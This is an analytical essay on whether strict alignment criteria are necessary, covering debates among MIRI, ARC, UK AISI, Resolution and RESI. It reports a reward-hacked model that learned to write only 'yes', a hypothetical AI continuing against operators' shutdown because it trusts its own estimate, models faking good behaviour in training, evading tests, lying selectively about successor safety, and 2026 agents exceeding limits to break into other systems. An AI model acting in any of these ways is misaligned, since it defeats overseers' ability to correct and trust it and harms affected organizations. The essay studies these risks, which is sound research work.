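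The two sides also meant different things by human values. Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would want after thinking much longer and knowing much more. GPT-4 is good evidence only about the first. But some of MIRI's defenders weren't asking for an AI that understood the second. One would have been satisfied with an AI that built equipment for scanning human brains and then shut itself down, a task that requires very little moral philosophy.

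Barnett seems to be at least partly right. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein worried that an AI might learn from its examples to value smiling animatronics, and a current language model can easily explain why those aren't happy people. So a formal definition of human values, one item on the old list, looks much less necessary than it did. This argument comes closer than the earlier ones to removing a requirement, though it leaves open why an AI would act on what it knows.

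### Whether training makes an AI care

Barnett, one of the optimists, allows in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might be faking its good behaviour, but he finds it more plausible that alignment carries over to new situations as other properties of these models do. He calls this significant evidence about smarter systems, though not proof.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, made a more detailed case after hearing Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023. Yudkowsky often argues from evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Pope thinks this comparison is misleading. Evolution could only adjust the genome, which sets up a learning process, and each child then has to learn what to value from scratch, whereas training adjusts the network itself. People who grow up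 with ice cream are therefore like a new AI trained on different data, rather than a finished AI that behaves oddly after deployment. People like ice cream because eating it rewards them, so Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things.

Pope also objects to one of Yudkowsky's favourite test problems, getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. MIRI liked problems of this kind, such as the machine that makes diamonds, because it thought a simple goal made alignment easier. Pope thinks a simple goal makes alignment harder for deep learning, because a network can learn from a vast record of human conduct but has no examples of anybody who cared only about strawberries. He wouldn't even want a technique that could give an AI any goal equally well. This is a strong objection to MIRI's way of choosing problems, since failure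 to solve the diamond problem may be little evidence about whether people can train a decent language model.

Pope's advice about rewards works only if whoever gives the reward can recognize a bad action, and he admits that this isn't easy. An optimistic commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes an experiment that went wrong in this way:

1. The commenter trained one language model by having another judge its writing and answer yes or no.
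2. The judge read the writing and gave its answer in the same stretch of text, so the word "yes" in the writing made it slightly more likely to answer yes.
3. The first model became a little more agreeable. Then it began its sentences with "yes", and later used the word several times in each.
4. In the end it wrote nothing else.

A good language model could explain why a page of yeses is a poor answer, but that knowledge doesn't stop training from rewarding it. Developers usually respond by stopping the training early, which the commenter considers the worst remedy because the model has already moved some way in the wrong direction. The commenter tells the story to show that people can find and repair such faults, and proposes better ways to do so. Soares could use the same story to argue the opposite, because he expects AI systems to end up caring about "correlates of the training signal",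 and the word "yes" was such a correlate.

The disagreement is now about how faithfully training transmits a goal, which people can study by experiment. That favours Pope's side, but MIRI's demand for an explanation would still apply to any goal that nobody can check by observing the system's behaviour.

### Value learning instead of an off switch

Another commenter on Soares's essay thinks that a system which wants to satisfy human values, and knows it is unsure what they are, will welcome correction as useful information. As it learns more, it will defer to people less, which the commenter considers right. A system that always obeyed whoever had access to its controls would also obey a criminal or dictator who got hold of them. On this view, MIRI was wrong to make corrigibility, or at least a strict version of it, a criterion for solving alignment.

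The reply is that corrigibility is for cases in which the system has learned the wrong values. Suppose an AI is spreading a medical treatment, and its operators want to stop it and check its code. The AI thinks that stopping will cause 10,000 deaths if the treatment is sound, and that continuing will cause 500,000 if it isn't. If it puts the chance of a fault at 1 percent, it expects 5,000 deaths from continuing and 9,900 from stopping, so it continues. At 10 percent it would stop. Whether it chooses well depends on whether it has judged its own reliability correctly, and the operators wanted to stop it because they doubted that.

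The commenter answers that an AI too closed-minded to notice its own errors couldn't do science well enough to be dangerous. But the AI in this example has considered that it might be faulty and made a bad estimate, as competent scientists sometimes do. The objection shows that total obedience would have drawbacks of its own, but not that people could safely do without a way to stop a system that has misjudged itself.

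### Errors that people can fix

Yudkowsky expected a rapid jump to superintelligence, which would leave no time to learn from failures. Christiano expected a gradual rise, and *What just happened?* concedes that events have vindicated him. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left alignment research because he thinks current strategies will be enough, bases much of his optimism on this gradual progress. Transformer reports that he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. He doesn't expect any one model to give its owner a decisive advantage, because new models cost so much and improve so slowly during training. Jan Leike similarly expects developers to improve their safeguards gradually, alongside their models.

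In the 2021 discussion, Shah explains how imperfect measures could help. A system that only proposes plans, for example, can cause a catastrophe only if its plans are too complicated for the people carrying them out to see where they lead. This restriction doesn't solve alignment, but it raises the level of intelligence at which failure becomes fatal, perhaps far enough for people to use such systems to make themselves safer. Yudkowsky answers that asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work is like asking for water that isn't wet, because an AI able to help with alignment research enough to matter would already be dangerous.

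Soares's best reply is that, however slowly AI improves, there will be a first time that a system really could take power. He compares testing a system before then to letting Bob, a future dictator, play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he'll do with an army. Someone with a good theory of Bob's mind might design a more revealing test, but they would still have to trust a new theory in conditions where it had never been tested. Newton's mechanics passed many tests, but it would give the wrong answer for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Soares also expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment doesn't.

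The gradual argument needs tests that keep working as AI systems advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers build ten generations of AI, each with a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and their tests catch 95 percent of such faults. The chance that at least one gets through is about 5 percent. If the tests catch only half of the faults in the last three generations, because those systems can recognize a test, the chance rises to about 17 percent. Progress is equally gradual in both cases, so a slow pace helps only if people use the time to improve the tests.

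This argument mainly affects urgency. It gives developers good reason to proceed with systems whose failures they can survive, but it would refute the demand for advance confidence only if every failure were survivable, including those of systems much more capable than people.

### What engineers could use

Agent foundations has produced little that engineers can use. Open Philanthropy's advisers said so in 2016, and MIRI's leaders later lost hope in the field. A contributor to the work on programs that use proofs to cooperate now calls it an extremely fun field without much connection to the AI that companies are developing. This criticism is especially damaging because it comes from someone who enjoys the subject and doesn't want it to fail.

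Critics also doubt that theory usually comes first. The commenter with the yes-writing model cites the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data by testing parts and gliders. They worked out how to steer once their gliders flew well enough. Insisting on a complete theory of steering before improving the gliders would have delayed progress on both. A defender of Soares replied that people understand flight far better than they understand language models, and that machine learning is more like ancient medicine, a collection of recipes that work for reasons nobody knows. The history of the steam engine supports both sides. Engines ran for over a century before thermodynamics matured, but James Watt's major improvement drew on Joseph Black's research on heat.

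The best defense of theory is that experimenters adopted many of its concepts, even without its theorems. They now test for deception and for models that learn the wrong goal, and both ideas owe a good deal to people who were thinking about systems that didn't exist yet. But most of these contributions came from informal argument, and few came from HRAD. This influence supports a loose version of the deconfusion case but gives little support to the pursuit of a precise theory.

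Wei Dai criticises MIRI's judgement, accusing it of having meant to build a self-improving AI with a tiny team. He bases this on plans from around 2013, which he doesn't remember MIRI clearly retracting. A former employee also told him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He also says that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task. Ngo suspects that Dai overstates how far MIRI intended to build such a system itself. Even if Dai's account is accurate, MIRI could have planned badly and still been right about what a solution to alignment requires.

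Dai gave up his own research on decision theory because of another worry. Rice and Manheim report that he feared such work might advance AI's abilities faster than its safety. Soares has a similar view of alignment research in general. He expects that anyone who comes to understand an AI well enough to direct it will first see many ways to make it more capable. This risk is a reason to pursue the criterion carefully, and perhaps to stop building AI in the meantime, but the criterion is still necessary.

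The lack of practical results is nonetheless the strongest argument against HRAD itself. MIRI wanted people to have good reason to trust a real system before they switched it on. HRAD as it stood had not met that standard, because nobody could connect its theorems to a real system.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The old criteria would be unnecessary if machine learning safety research were going to succeed, but none of this shows that it will. Some researchers have moved towards thinking it will, and Garriga-Alonso has accepted this outright. David Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk partly because current models are more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker AI systems to watch stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, says that simple forms of AI-assisted oversight have worked better than he expected.

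Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for stress-testing alignment, accepts much of the good news but still thinks the hard part lies ahead. He wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the former Anthropic memo, in late 2025. He likes current models enough that he'd find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would want. People can still read what these models do and tell whether it is bad, but once a system does things too complex for anyone to judge, its developers will no longer have correct answers to train it on.

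At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways training might produce a badly misaligned model, along with the chance that each would be catastrophic. The memo revisits them.

| Source of misalignment | Chance he gave in 2024 | What he thought by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at a large enough scale | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, so he lowered it to 1–5% |
| Reward training that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
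| Reward training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have barely begun such training |

Long tasks worry him because a system that has to run a company for years will do better if it acquires money and influence and keeps itself running. A system with long-term goals of its own would also have reason to behave well in training, so that nobody would change them. Training based only on its results would then fail to correct those goals.

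Hubinger's remedies are mostly experimental. He wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models to practise on, and to study what goes on inside networks. But he wants these methods to produce a training process that people can trust in advance, even when they can't understand everything the system does or reliably tell whether the training is working. That standard is very close to MIRI's demand for justified confidence, though Hubinger has spent years testing real models at a leading company.

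A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks Hubinger underrates the evidence from existing AI, which is very capable but doesn't always look like ruthless optimization. The commenter argues that language models start out benign and that reward training selects only weakly for anything else, so making one dangerous would take far more selection than developers are ever likely to apply. This is the most direct challenge to the theorists' picture of a dangerous agent. It could turn out to be right, but that depends partly on how much reward training companies do, which they will probably decide on commercial grounds.

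In the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading companies went beyond their assigned limits and broke into other organizations' systems. One of Ngo's readers wrote that technical safety had become surprisingly good, a remark Ngo found bizarre given those incidents. The reader agreed that the incidents showed a problem with current systems, and perhaps with the companies' culture, but still thought that several lines of research looked real, including mathematical theories of learning. Ngo pointed out that these hadn't come from the prosaic school.

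The incidents are evidence against the view that developers had already dealt with obvious misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence that people need a theory, because people noticed the break-ins and survived them. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to learn from failures of this kind, and Hubinger considers them the easy part. The optimists' case will be much stronger if similar incidents become rare as models grow more capable, and if outsiders can confirm that the models aren't merely hiding them better.

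The optimists' own estimates don't show that the criteria were unnecessary. Dalrymple's reduced estimate still leaves a substantial risk of extinction, and Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Leike, who thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. Greenblatt expects a lot to start breaking down once they are. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards set for nuclear reactors.

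Hubinger and his commenter disagree about something observable. Researchers already test models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, and a company could train a model on long tasks of that kind. If the model then sought money and influence that its task didn't require, that would be evidence for Hubinger's view. If it behaved well, that would support the commenter's view, but only as far as its developers could tell good behaviour from an imitation of it.

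## New theory organizations and the standards they set

If strict criteria disappeared because theorists lost their standing, some of those criteria should return as theorists regain it. Since 2025 theorists have regained a good deal of it. The UK government organized a fund that has paid for 60 alignment projects in fields from learning theory to economics. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. A winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, helped found an institute to make superintelligence safe by design. The people running these efforts have set demanding standards, though most of these standards are looser than MIRI's.

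### Predicting what a network will do

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, according to the Longterm Wiki. ARC kept doing theory while most funders preferred experiments. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy granted it $1.25 million over two years for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people worked full-time on ARC's main agenda in 2025.

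Developers usually learn how a model behaves by running it. ARC wants to estimate from the network itself how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. Developers could then train the model until that estimate was acceptably small.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. The chance of all three is one in 10^18, so a developer would need about 10^18 random trials to measure it. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million trials in total. But this estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An ARC researcher therefore describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces that "can't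 conspire against you".

ARC calls this kind of reasoning mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but 100 sampled inputs all give 1. A pollster would conclude that the average was close to 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the observed values for those 100 inputs but keeps an average of 0 for the rest until there is a structural reason to change it. This makes sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people try, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program.

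ARC's standard for its methods is the matching sampling principle, which holds that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of the network's weights and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". MIRI had wanted people to know why a system should be expected to do its job. ARC's plan would require people to understand why the estimator is reliable, but not how the model works.

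### An average without samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for untrained networks with random weights. Each layer has *n* units. A unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight and adds up the results. In most of the experiments, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

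The average output of a unit in the first layer is easy to calculate. For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights of 3 and 4. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing the negative half with zeros gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate made by running 1,000 random inputs through the unit would typically be off by about 0.09.

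Later layers are harder, because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues handle this as follows:

1. They describe each layer's outputs with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how much the outputs vary and how they vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.
2. They choose a highest order, *K*, and ignore everything above it, apart from one extra total when *K* is odd.
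3. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, using the weights and an approximation to the step that removes negative numbers.
4. At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

For networks of large width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight. Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is fixed and the target accuracy is high enough, their method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor that grows with the width. However, the proof assumes polynomials in place of the step that removes negative numbers.

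A more obvious version of the method would have failed. Two different units in a wide network are only weakly correlated, so the terms that the approximation drops are tiny. But each unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and the terms dropped in that case stay large however wide the network is. The theory predicted this, and the researchers added corrections. When they removed the corrections as a check, the error stopped falling with width, as predicted.

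In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions that used fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much arithmetic as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 percent. That many samples would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one such event.

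### From random networks to trained ones

Wu and colleagues have good guarantees for their method only on untrained, random networks, which have no goals to hide. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

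In an overview written in a personal capacity, the ARC researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial case of finding structure in a trained network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher would consider it "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing on simple examples. ARC also needs a way to handle real inputs, since nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask a chatbot.

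Cryptography suggests another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does on particular inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished network could be hopeless. ARC proposes to watch the training process from start to finish and record each piece of structure as training adds it. An outsider with only the finished weights couldn't do this.

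Finally, somebody has to define what counts as a good or catastrophic output. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. It includes MIRI's old question of how a system should defer to people, and the related problem of telling whether an AI has made the world better or only made its user think so.

Christiano returned to run ARC in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months. MIRI never gave Open Philanthropy anything so easy to check. ARC has also launched a public contest in which outsiders can try to improve on its estimates for random networks.

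### Guarantees that need enough resources

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had brought these funders together, chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies that judge their own models mostly by behaviour were helping to pay for theory, including some of ARC's work on random networks.

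In May 2025, UK AISI's Alignment Team argued that experiments on current models may be too weak to show that future ones are safe, and that formally verifying a whole system may be too hard. As a middle option, the team proposed asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a specified property if it has enough resources, such as training time and good human data. Developers would then need separate evidence that real training comes close to what the proof assumes.

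The team's main example is debate, which is supposed to reward honest answers. A developer who relied on it would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
4. It is safe enough for them to be correct most of the time.

Theorists already know of a problem with the second claim. In some versions of debate, a dishonest system can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent an impossibly long time to find. AISI's researchers were working on a new version of debate to prevent this.

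The fourth claim is also difficult. Suppose a proof guarantees that a system answers honestly 99.99 percent of the time. It could still give 100 dishonest answers to a million questions. If these are scattered at random, most may do little harm. But a capable system might be able to save its lies for questions about whether its successor is safe. AISI's team names this as the worst case, and ordinary learning theory doesn't cover it.

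Some grants fund research that doesn't aim at guarantees. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This might let developers predict which of many possible solutions training will find. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the fund deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates.

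The fund's future is uncertain. It had planned to take new applications in the summer of 2026, but a similar programme is now unlikely this year, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute does expect to make other academic grants.

### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus, which started with a grant from Manifund, works on singular learning theory. Classical statistics usually assumes that one setting of a model's parameters fits best, but this isn't true of neural networks. A tiny network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* will multiply it by 6 for infinitely many pairs of values, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. In large networks the good settings form complicated shapes, and singular learning theory uses their geometry to study which solutions a network is likely to learn.

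UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that a network can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, whose methods now apply to models with billions of parameters.

In June 2026 Murfet and his colleagues Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi joined researchers from AISI's Alignment Team to start an organization called Sequent, led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution because a friend's start-up was already using the name Sequent.

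The founders think learning theory and methods such as debate each have something the other lacks. Learning theory might show which features of training affect a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. Methods such as debate might supply the right training signal, but they are useless if practical training never reaches the solution their theory describes.

Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution aims for "higher confidence" in aligned outcomes than the AI companies' experiments can give. Its founders want principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in situations people control will also behave well in ones they can't easily control, such as long tasks in the outside world. They plan to pursue many lines of research at once and admit that all of them could fail.

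They hope to prove guarantees for simplified training processes, not for neural networks, and then move real training as close to those processes as possible. They write that people would ideally prove an approach to superintelligence safe before building it, but will probably have to "settle well short of this ideal".

Resolution wanted to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution and Coefficient Giving agreed on the grant within six weeks of their first conversation.

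### RESI and the example of cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has the strictest criterion of the new groups. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to found it with the cryptographers Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs. They want designers to specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms whose guarantees "can be analyzed before deployment". RESI accepts that testing is crucial for finding failures but argues, as MIRI did, that testing can't show that an important class of failures is absent.

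The founders take cryptography as their model. For a long time people invented codes, other people broke them, and the inventors patched them. Then researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that provably meet the definitions, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. In one standard definition, the attacker picks two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and must guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess noticeably better than chance.

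That definition covers every efficient attacker, whatever its goals or reasoning, so cryptographers never needed a theory of attackers' minds. RESI's founders hope for something similar with AI. Verification and delegation, which may be one of their first topics, shows how this could work. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check the answer is easy, so a person can safely accept factors from an untrusted machine.

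Many important tasks, such as devising a business strategy or a medical research plan, have no such check, which weakens the comparison. A cryptographer also only has to keep an attacker out, while the developer of an untrusted AI wants it to do useful work, often with access to people and computers. RESI's founders know that definitions are the hard part, and they expect some of their results to show that a goal is impossible as stated. They have not yet announced their working groups, so they have no results of their own to judge.

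RESI's funding is also unclear. Its donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists two donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet, but not the amounts they gave.

### Comparison with MIRI's demands

| Group | Closest demand of MIRI's | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | An explanation of why safety holds | An algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but people needn't understand it |
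| UK AISI's Alignment Team | Formal proof | The proof is about an idealized training process, and experiments have to connect it to a real one |
| Resolution | Justified confidence | Confidence has to be higher than current methods give, with no stated level that would be enough |
| RESI | Formal proof and explanation | The guarantees may come from mechanisms around a system, whatever reasoning goes on inside it |

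None of these groups requires a full theory of agency. RESI's possible first topics include modular design, incentives, cryptography and law. Resolution lists agent foundations as one interest among many and hopes to apply some of its ideas to existing language models. ARC intends its methods for any computation, agent or not. It keeps Wentworth's hope of predicting even an opaque network but drops the theory of agents.

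MIRI's demand that goals survive self-modification hasn't returned as a main criterion either. ARC comes closest, because the catastrophes it wants to estimate include a model sabotaging the training of its successor. But this would be one of many such catastrophes, and ARC would presumably have to repeat the estimate for each new model, whereas MIRI wanted a theory that covered the whole chain of successors.

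MIRI and ARC differ most on what should happen if the research fails. MIRI considered failure to achieve corrigibility a reason to abandon a project, and now wants a halt until people understand far more. Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan". He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 percent, so he evidently thinks they will probably last that long. On his view, a developer could reasonably proceed without the theory if other methods were working.

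Resolution's founders are somewhere in between. They are staying outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles, but they haven't said how bad the obstacles would have to be. "Higher confidence" is also relative, so an improvement from 70 to 80 percent would meet that standard. Hardly anyone at MIRI would call a 20 percent chance of catastrophe acceptable. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

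Resolution is the closest thing so far to a well-funded theory group that is free to choose its own standard. It chose a weaker one than its founders' ideal, which counts against the idea that the old criteria lacked only money. But its founders say they chose it because time is short. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they don't argue that a proof would be unnecessary if people had longer. They also published their standard while they were still raising money, and Coefficient Giving had already asked for principled theory in 2025, so they may have worded their aims to appeal to funders.

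### Why the backing returned

The new groups and their backers mostly say they are motivated by worry about current methods. The Alignment Project describes today's methods as probably insufficient for future systems. Christiano worries more specifically that penalizing bad behaviour in training may teach a model to avoid getting caught, and he thinks evidence from the last few years makes this look more likely. If such a model became powerful enough, it might stop people from regaining control of it, because their regaining control would also lead to a penalty.

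Christiano's opinion is especially relevant here because his 2016 argument about prosaic AI did much to make theory look unnecessary. He still thinks the forecast was good, but he now says that he underrated scientific understanding and that it should make up the large majority of work on alignment. He had money and prestige throughout, so a change in his standing can't explain why he now puts more emphasis on understanding.

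Theorists also had better problems to offer. AISI's team thought the field could take on ten times as many alignment theorists just to work on well-defined problems that already existed. Many of these problems require little knowledge of the rest of the field. ARC's work on random networks partly answers Open Philanthropy's earlier complaints about relevance and feedback, because it concerns neural networks and anyone can measure the error. Theorists seem to be winning back support with new arguments, although most of the results are still about very simple cases.

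Credentials also helped the new groups. Resolution's founders cite their own scientific reputations as a reason to expect good theorists to join them. Irving had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, so nobody could easily dismiss him as someone who didn't understand deep learning. Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, advised the Alignment Project before she helped start RESI. In her statement for UK AISI, she called the search for provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI is such an attractive target for attackers. MIRI had also argued that a safety method must withstand an intelligent opponent, but the argument is much harder for a funder to ignore when it comes from Goldwasser.

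A newer reason is that AI has made mathematics easier to do. Resolution's founders say that AI systems can now make real progress in theory, citing mainly a system that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. They think theory suits automation especially well because researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to screen out false progress. RESI plans to use AI agents for everything from suggesting ideas to checking proofs, and ARC is hiring someone to lead its automation.

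The improvements in coding agents and AI mathematics that Resolution's founders cite can't explain the whole revival, because the Alignment Project opened in July 2025, before those improvements. The founders also warn that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think AI is still worse at it than the best researchers.

Funders also had much more money to spend. Resolution's founders expect large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich through Anthropic. A funder whose budget is growing this fast can support theory without cutting anything else, so a large grant is weaker evidence that the funder now prefers theory to experiments. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organization in *Import AI 461*, even though Resolution's founders had called most of the companies' work "essentially reactive".
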